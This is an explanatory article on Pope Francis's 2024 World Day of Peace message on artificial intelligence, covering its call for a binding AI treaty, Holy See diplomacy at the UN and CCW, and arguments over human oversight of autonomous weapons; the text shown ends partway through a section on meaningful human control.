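# Pope Francis's 2024 World Day of Peace message on artificial intelligence and peace

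## What the message is and what it says about AI

Pope Francis's *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023) is his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024. Popes have issued such a message every year since Paul VI began the observance in 1968, and this one was the 57th. Francis, who led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025, signed it on 8 December 2023, and the Vatican published it on 14 December. In it, he makes two separate requests to governments. He urges them to adopt a binding international treaty on AI in general, and he calls for human oversight of weapon systems. He does not ask for a ban or a moratorium (a temporary halt) on autonomous weapons.

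The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department in charge, had announced the theme on 8 August 2023. Its announcement, *Tema del Messaggio per la Giornata Mondiale della Pace 2024* (2023), gives the theme in the plural, "Intelligenze artificiali e Pace" (artificial intelligences and peace). The final title is singular, but Francis kept the plural in the body of the text, where it contributes to his argument.

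Francis addresses the message to "God's People", meaning the Catholic faithful, to heads of state and government, to leaders of other religions and civil society, and ultimately to everyone. Its standing is different for Catholics, who receive it as ordinary papal teaching. It ranks well below an encyclical (the kind of letter popes use for major teaching) and defines no doctrine. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, taught that Catholics owe a pope's teaching religious assent even when he doesn't claim infallibility. It said they should judge how firmly he means a point by the kind of document, how often he repeats the point and how he expresses it. By that test, the passages on human dignity, a constant theme of Francis's encyclicals, carry more weight than the proposal for a treaty, which is a practical judgement about means that a faithful Catholic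 could dispute.

The message has no legal force for states, and no government has to respond to it. It can influence them only by persuasion, partly through the Holy See, the Church's central government, whose diplomats attend negotiations between states.

### How the Vatican presented it

Cardinal Michael Czerny, the Jesuit who heads the dicastery, introduced the message to reporters on 14 December together with three academics. In his speech, Czerny (2023), in *The 2024 Peace Message*, called AI a "sign of the times", a Catholic phrase for a new human reality that the Church tries to interpret in the light of the Gospel. He described Francis as "no luddite". He also asked the reporters to imagine that someone had issued a similar call to responsibility at the start of the industrial revolution, a remark that Rome Reports' *Artificial intelligence* (2023) preserves. (The first great papal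 letter on industrial labour, *Rerum Novarum*, came in 1891, when the factories were several generations old.)

At the press conference presenting the message, Czerny was blunter than the text, so quoting his remarks as if they were the message overstates it. Francis writes that industrial AI is rapidly taking over jobs and that there is a "substantial risk" of a few people gaining while many grow poorer. Czerny said the machines "are wiping out more and more jobs, with major increases in poverty", as though the poverty were already here. On war, Czerny said that AI removes human responsibility from the battlefield, so that in the end "just an algorithm" drops the bomb. Francis writes more cautiously that remote control has weakened people's sense of responsibility for what their weapons do.

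The Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza Stampa per la presentazione del Messaggio del Santo Padre Francesco* (2023) contains the full speeches of the other three speakers, who each addressed one theme. Riccardo Lufrani, a Dominican priest who teaches theology at LUMSA University in Rome, was the most speculative. He called AI an ontological change in human reality that needs its own philosophy and a "theology of the techno-sciences". Mathieu Guillermin of the Catholic University of Lyon warned against attending only to what people can measure. He gave the example of a weather model that forecasts well without any theory of the weather, and asked whether science exists only to predict or also to understand.

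Barbara Caputo, who teaches AI at the Polytechnic University of Turin, made the most concrete complaint. She said students learn generative AI properly only by building and training models, but too few universities have the computers for it. Supercomputers mostly serve private research, she said, often even when the public has paid for them. Catholic News Service's *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says* (2023) also reports her warning that profit becomes the overriding motive as data, talent, money and computing power gather in fewer hands. Her concern is close to Francis's own worry about owners, but she also explains how the problem arises.

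The Vatican's own summaries emphasize different parts of the message. Zengarini's (2023) Vatican News report, *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI*, mentions the treaty in its opening lines. *World Day of Peace 2024*, the web summary from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, mentions neither the treaty nor weapons. It covers regulation and "the development of international law", but gives more space to why the Church takes an interest in AI. Czerny explains there that the Church cares about anything that affects peace, and that the use of these systems "seems to be more powerful than our human ability to direct and manage them".

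### The eight sections

Both summaries have some basis in the text, because weapons and the treaty take up a small part of it. The message runs as follows:

1. Science and technology as products of a God-given intelligence, able to serve peace but also to put human survival at risk.
2. What AI is, and why nobody can assume that it will do good.
3. Machine learning, with the unreliability of machine-written text as the main example.
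4. The "sense of limit", and the danger of trying to control everything through technology.
5. "Burning issues for ethics": automated decisions about people, manipulation, surveillance and work.
6. Weapons, including the call for human oversight, followed by peaceful uses of AI and the idea of "algor-ethics".
7. Education, which should above all teach critical thinking about data and online content.
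8. International law, including the call for a treaty.

### What Francis takes AI to be

The general account of AI is mostly in section 2, which Francis begins by denying that technology is neutral. He argues that research and invention are human activities, so their direction reflects the values of the people and the age behind them. He says their results have an ethical side too, because people designed the experiments and directed production towards a goal.

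At the press conference, Czerny defended a narrower claim than Francis's, which makes no exception for simple tools. Czerny said that a hammer is neutral because its good or evil depends on the user's intentions and not the maker's, whereas developers "build in" their values when they make an AI system. His version is easier to defend and is enough to support the rest of the message.

Francis describes two ways that values get into a system, neither of which requires anyone to intend harm. In section 4, he says that algorithms extrapolate from data, and that when the data come from an unjust environment, the results tend to repeat the injustice. In section 2, he says that online systems sort information by criteria that users do not always perceive.

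He then notes that science has no single definition of AI. The term covers many theories and techniques for making machines reproduce or imitate human cognitive abilities. Francis prefers to speak of "forms of intelligence" for two reasons. First, each system is "fragmentary" because it imitates only certain functions of human intelligence, and he sees an "unbridgeable gap" between any such system and a person. Second, the systems differ greatly, and people should always regard them as "socio-technical systems", whose effects depend on their technical design, the aims of their owners and developers, and the situation in which they are used. For example, the same face-recognition code can unlock a phone or pick a protester out of a crowd.

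These two reasons are independent. If engineers built a machine that could imitate every function of human intelligence, "fragmentary" would no longer describe it, but its effects would still depend on who owned it and for what purpose. Francis applies the socio-technical point to any device "regardless of its underlying technology", so it should remain true for longer than his description of AI as fragmentary.

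Francis writes that AI will benefit humanity only if people act responsibly and respect the values he listed in a March 2023 speech: "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". Because designers' good intentions are not enough, he also wants institutions that examine the ethical issues and protect the rights of those who use forms of AI "or are affected by them". The last phrase includes people such as asylum seekers whose files go through an automated system they never use themselves.

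Francis also expects AI to relieve people of drudgery and to make manufacturing and transport more efficient. He hopes it will bring innovations in farming, education and culture.

### From mortgages to peace

Many of Francis's concerns about AI are only distantly related to war. He connects them to peace by defining it broadly, though only near the end of the message, as the fruit of relationships in which people recognise one another's dignity and of cooperation for everybody's development. By this definition, a system that treats people unjustly damages peace directly, even if no fighting follows. But Francis also makes causal claims, which need more support than the definition provides.

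Francis warns that some AI systems write fluently but still "hallucinate", meaning they produce statements that look plausible but are unfounded or biased. He argues that propagandists can use these systems to spread false news, which reduces public trust in the media and feeds conflict. He also lists election interference, surveillance, digital exclusion and growing individualism, and says that all these problems "risk fueling conflicts and hindering peace".

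Francis links bias in AI to peace through inequality. He writes that an AI system might soon decide who is a reliable applicant for a mortgage, who suits a job, which convict will probably offend again or who receives asylum. Because these systems remove layers of human mediation, he argues, an error that one official might have made once can be repeated across thousands of cases and become a social inequality. Earlier, in section 4, he warns that democratic societies and peaceful coexistence are in danger where knowledge and wealth are concentrated in a few hands. His worry about lost work depends on the same link between inequality and peace, although he doesn't repeat it in the passage on jobs, where he asks the international community to give high priority to employment and just wages.

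Francis has another reason to worry about surveillance and the scoring of people. A social credit system, in which an authority rates people by their recorded behaviour, ranks citizens, and he expects this to cause "power conflicts" because the ranking affects real people and not just online profiles. He also objects to the scoring itself, because a person is more than a set of data and a score built on past conduct can deny someone the chance to change and leave that past behind. This second objection is probably the most distinctive point in the section, because it would hold even if the scores were accurate.

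Francis supports none of his causal claims with an example or a statistic. All sixteen footnotes are to Church documents; two cite the Second Vatican Council and the rest cite his own writings and addresses. That is normal for a papal message, but a reader who doubts, for example, his claim that machine-written falsehoods make conflict more likely will find no evidence for it in the message.

### The "sense of limit" and "algor-ethics"

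Francis traces these separate worries to a single attitude, which he calls the technocratic paradigm. The phrase, from his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*, describes an alliance of technology and the economy that judges everything by efficiency and tends to ignore whatever lies outside its immediate interests. His remedy is a "sense of limit". He warns that human beings are mortal, and that if they try to overcome every limit through technology, they risk losing control over themselves and sliding into a "technological dictatorship".

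The same section describes a second limit, on knowledge. Francis writes that algorithms give statistical approximations, not guaranteed predictions, and that some part of reality will always escape quantification. In his speech to the Holy See Press Office, Guillermin connected the two limits, saying that people who can't bear a limit on their power to control things will also be slow to admit a limit on what they can know by measuring. The religious part of the argument, that accepting one's limits is a condition for receiving fulfilment as a gift, will persuade mainly believers, but the statistical part doesn't depend on it. An official who treats a risk score as a certainty is making a mistake, whatever one's religious beliefs. Francis adds that reliance on such systems can hide who was responsible for a decision and let producers escape their obligations.

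The message's constructive proposal is "algor-ethics", a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics". Francis had already used the idea in February 2020, with the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body for bioethics. He means a dialogue across disciplines through which values shape the development of algorithms. Under this approach, called "ethics by design", developers consider ethical questions from the first research through testing, production and marketing, instead of reviewing the ethics of the finished product. He does not explain how a team should resolve a conflict between two of his values, such as privacy and transparency. In section 8 he says that societies still have to identify the values that should underlie regulation, and that the poor and powerless should have a voice in the debate.

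### The Holy See in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, where the Holy See's standing differs from body to body. At the UN it is an observer, so it can speak in debates but cannot vote in the General Assembly. Humphriss (2020), in *The Holy See at the UN*, dates this status to 6 April 1964, and Vatican City State's *Partecipation in International Organizations* confirms it for New York, Geneva and Vienna. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero held the Geneva post in September 2025. The heading of his speech on cluster munitions, *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero* (2025), gives his titles as apostolic nuncio (a papal ambassador) and permanent observer.

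The Conference on Disarmament is a separate forum where 65 states negotiate disarmament treaties. It has produced none since its members negotiated the nuclear test ban in 1996. The Holy See joined the 2024 session as a non-member participant. In *Iran's Statement on the Participation of the Holy See*, the Iranian diplomat Aliabadi (2024) welcomed this on 7 February but complained that some members had turned down Palestine, which has the same UN status as the Holy See.

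The Holy See is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes it among the 128 parties. The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a new protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon, but the usual working description is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A drone whose pilot picks the target over a video link does not fit this description, even if software helps to fly it. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI, since a simple sensor and a fixed rule can be enough to trigger an attack.

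A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties to the CCW, does the detailed work on these weapons. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes that mandate and reports that the Dutch chair has developed a "rolling text" of such elements since 2024. The GGE can draft and report, but it can't open treaty negotiations. That decision lies with the Review Conference, a periodic meeting of all the parties. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) gives the dates of the seventh conference as 16–20 November 2026.

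Consensus in the CCW means that a proposal passes only if no party objects, whether it concerns procedure or substance. On the first morning of that conference, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). As a full party, the Holy See has the same formal power to block proposals, but like every other party it cannot pass one over an objection. The week ended without a mandate to negotiate, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

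## The call for a binding international treaty on AI

The treaty request takes up one sentence of section 8, the last section of the message. Francis urges "the global community of nations" to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". He reaches the request in four steps:

1. AI operates on a global scale.
2. Sovereign states are responsible for regulating its use at home, but their rules are not enough.
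3. International organisations can play a "decisive role" in helping states reach agreements, and in coordinating how states apply and enforce them.
4. States should therefore adopt a binding treaty.

Francis only implies the second half of step 2, and he doesn't explain why national rules fall short. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the usual reasons: AI markets and risks cross borders, and differing national rules fragment regulation. Some states also have few relevant rules. Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the information-technology regulations they needed. The figure comes from an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*.

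The move from step 3 to step 4 also needs further argument. States often coordinate through voluntary standards and declarations, so the usefulness of international organisations doesn't show that an agreement has to be binding. Francis argued for binding agreements in earlier encyclicals, two of which he cites in the footnotes to this passage.

### The encyclicals behind the request

The first footnote cites paragraphs 170–175 of *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical on human fraternity (published by Vatican Radio with a recording as *Fratelli Tutti Audiobook*, 2022). There Francis begins with the financial crisis of 2007–08. He thinks the response to it gave more freedom to the truly powerful, "who always find a way to escape unscathed". He argues that nation states are losing power mainly because finance and business operate across borders and governments don't. He calls for stronger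 international institutions, with officials appointed by agreement among governments and the power to impose sanctions. He prefers multilateral agreements to bilateral ones because they do more to protect weaker states.

This argument applies fairly well to AI. A small country that bargains alone with a foreign AI company or its home government has little leverage, but under a multilateral treaty it would get the same terms as everyone else. Francis also lists technological power as one of the kinds of power that law should spread among many holders.

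The footnoted paragraphs go further than the message. In them Francis asks for a UN reform that would give the family of nations "real teeth", in the English translation. He took the phrase from Benedict XVI, and most other translations are closer to making the idea of a family of nations concrete, while the Latin word means "effective". He also wants legal limits to stop a few countries from taking control of the institutions, and he stresses the sovereignty of each member state. A commentary in the Catholic Herald judged him more cautious about global governance than his predecessors, but in *Laudato Si’* (2015) he had quoted, with approval, Benedict's call for "a true world political authority". The footnote can therefore be cited both by supporters of a treaty with a strong enforcement agency and by those who want only an agreement between sovereign states.

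The second footnote cites paragraph 177 of *Laudato Si’*, on the environment, where Francis says that states must plan, oversee and enforce within their own borders, and that law exists to promote best practice as well as to avoid bad practice. He repeats the second point almost word for word in the message and makes it a condition on the treaty, saying that regulation should also stimulate "new and creative approaches" and encourage individuals and groups to act. The same paragraph of *Laudato Si’* calls for intervention where risks are only "potential or uncertain". Francis left that out of the message, although it would have helped him argue for regulating AI before the damage is plain. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) made that argument a few months later, asking states to regulate such technologies "in a preventative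 manner".

His other condition is that the debate should include the poor and the powerless, but he does not say how. In *Fratelli Tutti* he praises civil society groups that make up for the failings of the international community, so he may expect such groups to speak for people whom governments ignore.

### What the request leaves open

Francis names no practice that the treaty should prohibit. He doesn't propose a body to run it, a way to verify that states comply, or a timetable. Other parts of the message could be developed into treaty provisions, though Francis doesn't do this himself. In section 5 he writes that manipulation by AI systems implies "a clear legal responsibility" for producers, deployers and governments, which could become a rule on liability. His objections to social credit systems could become a ban.

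It is also unclear whether the treaty would cover military AI. The phrase "in its many forms", read literally, includes weapons, but Francis doesn't mention weapons in section 8. He discusses them in section 6, where he asks for human oversight without saying which legal instrument should ensure it. Holy See diplomats pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons separately.

### An international organisation for AI

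Two years before the message, the Holy See had proposed a new international organisation for AI. Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* reports that John Putzer, then in charge of the Holy See's Geneva mission, suggested it in December 2021 at the sixth Review Conference of the CCW. The organisation would secure every state's right to join in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses".

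That wording closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which provides for the same kind of exchange for peaceful nuclear energy. The nuclear treaty also includes duties not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, and provides for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The organisation Putzer describes has a sharing role but no inspectors. It could help poorer countries catch up, but it could not enforce a treaty unless states gave it further powers.

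Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's equivalent of a foreign minister, repeated the proposal at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2023. His speech covered subjects from Ukraine to religious freedom, but the Associated Press, in The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, counted its remarks on AI among the most extensive of that year's debate. In *Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity* (2023), Gallagher said that states should negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and observe a moratorium until they finish. He also said the Holy See supported an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence, but he did not ask for a treaty on AI in general.

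Eleven weeks later, Francis asked for the general treaty but made neither of Gallagher's requests. The proposals are compatible, since a treaty could set the rules while an organisation spread the knowledge needed to follow them, but neither man explained how they would work together.

Gallagher's proposal for a new institution is also hard to square with his earlier statement in the same speech that UN reform should not rest mainly on multiplying "meetings, speeches, structures or institutions". He wanted a clearer line between states and civil society, "or those who pretend to represent it", while Francis wanted neglected people to have a voice in the debate. On AI specifically, however, Gallagher called for dialogue among all actors.

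### Objections to a general treaty

A treaty on every form of AI may be too broad to be useful. It would have to cover mortgage scoring, chatbots, factory robots and perhaps missiles. A rule that fits all of these will probably be a statement of principle, because a rule precise enough to enforce against one will hardly fit the others. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* similarly found that states raised such different issues in the Security Council's debate of 24 September 2025 that the Council would need to narrow its focus if it wanted to continue. Supporters of a general treaty can answer that states could follow the CCW's model, agreeing on general duties first and leaving particular uses to protocols. The difficult negotiations would then come later, and may fail.

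The Holy See's own statements provide evidence that treaty-making is too slow. Monsignor Daniel Pacho, its representative at a Conference on Disarmament session in February 2026, said the Conference had for years "been held hostage to a stalemate" (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026). In New York that June, the Holy See Mission (2026) described a "widening gap" between the pace of technology and the slower development of norms and safeguards. A week after the 2024 World Day of Peace, Francis had told ambassadors that organisations created to foster security and cooperation could no longer unite all their members "around one table" and risked splitting into "clubs" of like-minded states (*Audience with the Diplomatic Corps accredited to the Holy See*, 2024).

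Francis concluded that states should repair those organisations. Someone who shares his diagnosis could just as well conclude that only a club of states could agree on anything soon. Francis would object that a club excludes the weaker states he most wanted a treaty to protect.

Enforcement is harder still. Waters (2024), in *World Leaders Sign First Global AI Treaty*, questioned how effective the Council of Europe's AI convention would be, especially given its exceptions for national security. That treaty is among mostly friendly governments. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, gave a partial answer in the September 2025 Security Council debate. He said that AI agreements have to be verifiable, as nuclear agreements are, because countries may not trust one another, and that researchers were working on software and hardware for this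 purpose. If they succeed, a treaty could include checks that rivals would accept. Without such checks, a state that complied would have to trust that the others were complying too, and the Pope's message offers nothing to reassure it.

### American opposition

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the same debate that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In another statement to the UN, the United States called efforts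 to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to what Francis requested. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and his message starts from each state's own responsibility to regulate and doesn't ask for a world regulator. But in the earlier paragraphs he cites, he did ask for institutions with the power to impose sanctions, and Kratsios plainly opposes such institutions. Careful drafting could clear up the misunderstanding about sovereignty, but not the disagreement over sanctions.

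Other governments at the debate were closer to Francis. Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez Acha Vásquez, urged an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI, which is nearly what Francis wants the treaty to regulate. Timothy Kabba of Sierra Leone, who shared Francis's worry about concentrated power, wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". China's Ma Zhaoxu called for consensus on global AI governance, which need not mean a treaty.

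These governments could go ahead without the United States, but the treaty would then fail to achieve much of its purpose. Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who also briefed the Council, said that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. Member countries could regulate what those companies sell in their markets, but not how the companies develop models in non-member countries. Francis wants rules on development as well as use.

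### What exists by December 2026

Francis asked for a binding treaty addressed to all nations and covering AI in general. None of the main international initiatives meets all three terms.

| Initiative | Binding? | Global? | General? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, for parties once it is in force | Open to all states, but few have signed | No, it leaves out national defence |
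| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Yes | Broad, but the launch of the Dialogue left out military AI |
| Manchester Compact | Probably not; still a proposal | Britain will seek it through the G20 | Broad principles centred on human control |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest to the treaty Francis called for. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its rules cover AI systems from design to decommissioning and aim to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Holy See took part in drafting it as an observer state, according to Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty*. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty* dates its adoption to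 17 May 2024, after years of negotiation. The Council's members and observers were therefore already drafting a binding AI treaty when Francis called for one in December 2023, but he doesn't mention it.

Francis's request remains broader than the Council of Europe's convention. The convention exempts defence, so it wouldn't cover Israel's use of AI in the Gaza war, as noted in GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*, even though Israel signed on the first day. It is also looser on private companies than on public authorities. Parties must address the risks that companies create, but they can choose how, and they declare their choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes the EU's declaration.

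The number of signatories has grown slowly. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, in September 2024, but Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed* noted the absence of many large Asian and Middle Eastern countries. Japan and Canada followed in February 2025. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories.

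A state that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe reports that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. At the end of June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still gave no date of entry into force for the EU.

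The UN's two bodies have a wider reach than the convention, but they make no rules. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* lists the Dialogue's topics, which include safety, the economic effects of AI and the gaps in capacity between rich and poor countries. The last topic resembles the purpose Putzer gave his proposed organisation, and the Dialogue gives poorer states at least some of the hearing Francis wanted for them.

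The Holy See welcomed both bodies but did not use them to press for the treaty Francis had called for. Its June 2026 statement on the panel does not mention a treaty. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Archbishop Balestrero called for "robust governance" and for accountability at every stage from developer to deployer. His speech drew on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. De Carvalho (2026), in *Holy See*, reports no request for a treaty in the speech.

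*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the newest proposal, Andy Burnham's call of 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These four aims are more specific than anything in Francis's section 8, and disclosure and independent checks would begin to fill its gap on verification. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes international principles, which suggests a political commitment rather than a treaty. The G20 also works by consensus, so a compact in its name would need American agreement.

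## The argument about autonomous weapons

Francis discusses weapons in two paragraphs of section 6, under the heading "Shall we turn swords into ploughshares?" His argument for human oversight takes only three sentences:

1. An autonomous weapon can never be a morally responsible subject.
2. The human capacity for moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms, and nobody can reduce it to programming a machine.
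3. For this reason, people must ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems".

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two sentences alone. A thermostat can't make moral judgements either, but it is acceptable to leave one unsupervised. Francis also needs the unstated premise that only someone who can judge a decision to kill, and answer for it afterwards, may make that decision.

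This premise supports a stronger demand than the oversight Francis asks for. An overseer might only watch a weapon and step in when something goes wrong, while the premise requires a person to decide. How much this matters depends on what counts as a decision to kill. An officer who sends a weapon into a valley to destroy any tank it finds has made a decision, but not about which tanks or crews. A government that wants such weapons can say that the officer's decision is enough. The Holy See's diplomats disagree. They look for meaningful human control in each engagement, the legal scholar Diego Mauri reports in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Francis doesn't take a side in the message.

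The unstated premise also rules out some old weapons. Crux's *Vatican official prohibit killer robots now before they become reality* (2018) describes the land mine as the first autonomous weapon, and nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on one. The Holy See can consistently accept this implication because it belongs to the treaty against anti-personnel mines, but a state that still keeps such mines has already rejected the premise in practice.

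### Where the argument came from

Most of the argument was nearly ten years old. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, made it on 13 May 2014 at the CCW's first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. He asked whether machines could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death" and answered no, even for machines whose programs complied with the law of war (Tomasi, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). He also stated the premise that Francis left out, which is that humans must always intervene meaningfully in such decisions. His remark that moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms" reappears in the message almost unchanged.

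The three adjectives come from John Putzer's speech to the Review Conference of December 2021. Zengarini quotes his call for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". Francis kept this wording but changed "supervision" to "oversight". Putzer also proposed the AI organisation in that speech.

The Pope's message was milder on weapons than the position his diplomats had held for years, because it left out their requests. According to Mauri, the Holy See had submitted a paper supporting prohibition in April 2016, and Putzer's speech called for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a moratorium until states had negotiated it.

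### Remote warfare and terrorists

Francis raises two other worries in the same passage, and human oversight would do little about either.

Francis also worries that the detachment of remote warfare dulls people's sense of the devastation they cause. This concern applies even to piloted drones, which pass the test in the main argument because a morally responsible person decides to fire. Tomasi (2013), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, had said that piloted drones and autonomous weapons "share much the same humanitarian implications". In 2014 he added that a government faces fewer political consequences at home for going to war when its side suffers no casualties.

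Having a person supervise the weapon from a distant screen would not restore that deterrent. The psychological argument, that distance hides the damage, is more doubtful because it doesn't always do so. A drone crew that watches a house for days and then sees the aftermath on video may understand the devastation better than a gunner who shells the house from miles away.

The other worry is that sophisticated weapons will reach terrorists, or people who want to destabilise legitimate governments. A group that means to murder civilians will ignore any rule about oversight, so the remedy would have to be limits on making and selling the weapons. Francis writes that the world has no need of new technologies that feed an unjust arms trade. Tomasi explained the danger more fully in 2014, saying that small states and armed groups probably couldn't develop complex autonomous weapons, but that copying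 them would not be very hard once larger states had developed them.

### Can commanders answer for the weapon?

A commander who launches a missile is responsible for the deaths it causes. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would sometimes be unfair to hold a commander responsible in the same way for an autonomous weapon, even if the weapon itself cannot be responsible. He starts from the principle that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines a weapon that learns from experience and attacks people its makers and users never meant it to target.

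The programmers can say they disclosed the risk, and that a learning system will do things they never programmed. The commander can say that the orders did not determine the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong because no one can fairly be held responsible for what it does. He compares it to sending child soldiers, who act on their own but can't be held fully responsible for what they do. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, and in 2014 Tomasi warned of a very similar "accountability vacuum".

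The responsibility gap is narrower than Sparrow suggests. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may attack the wrong people is morally responsible for taking that risk. Convicting the commander of a war crime is harder, since prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) offers another answer, collective responsibility, in which the people who design, buy and use a weapon would share responsibility. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examined the arguments from the responsibility gap, human dignity and human agency, and concluded that some of them fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

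But these replies don't make oversight unnecessary. A commander can fairly be held responsible for an attack only if he or she knows what the weapon will probably do and has some power to limit or stop it. Anyone who insists that commanders stay responsible therefore has a reason to accept Francis's conclusion.

The Holy See would still object to autonomous weapons if the gap closed completely. Mauri describes a case in which an autonomous weapon kills a combatant lawfully and nobody is guilty of wrongdoing. The Holy See's objection still applies, because no human controlled the decision to kill.

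### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that soldiers commit crimes partly out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which robots don't feel. A robot also doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it is surer of the target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that would break them. He expected such machines to obey the law better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

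Tomasi addressed this idea by name in 2014. He said that programming an "ethical governor" to comply with the law, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because human beings would still have no meaningful part in the decision. He valued soldiers' reluctance to kill and the compassion they sometimes show in battle. Mauri points out that this reply is legally weak because the law doesn't require anyone, human or machine, to spare a legitimate target. In 2015 the Holy See added that a human being can break the letter of a rule to protect its spirit. A governor of Arkin's kind can't do this because it can only apply the rules it has.

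The Holy See's working paper for the 2021 Review Conference, which UNODA lists as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, follows the same line of argument. *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (2024) cites it for the claim that no set of algorithms, "no matter how complex", can replicate the human capacity for moral judgement. Putzer told the conference that only humans understand the connection between cause and effect, and that autonomous weapons could never understand the meaning of their actions. Arkin could accept all of this and still ask why it should matter to a civilian whom a frightened soldier would shoot but a robot would spare.

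If Arkin is right about the numbers, keeping humans in charge will mean more innocent deaths, and neither Tomasi nor Francis says whether human control justifies them. This is the hardest question for the Holy See. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) address it in *Programmed to Obey*, where they argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Arkin's account of emotion is also one-sided. *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), an article on the Red Cross's (ICRC) law and policy blog, calls emotions "indispensable" for flexible moral reasoning, although people blame them for erratic behaviour in war.

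Much of the dilemma disappears if the software can only veto shots. An ethical governor fitted to a soldier's weapon could block an unlawful shot while leaving every decision to fire with the soldier. The message does not rule this out, and it would keep a good part of the benefit Arkin hopes for. It would not help where the machine's advantage is being able to wait when a soldier can't.

### What would count as oversight?

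The parties to the CCW agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that the consensus goes no further, and that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

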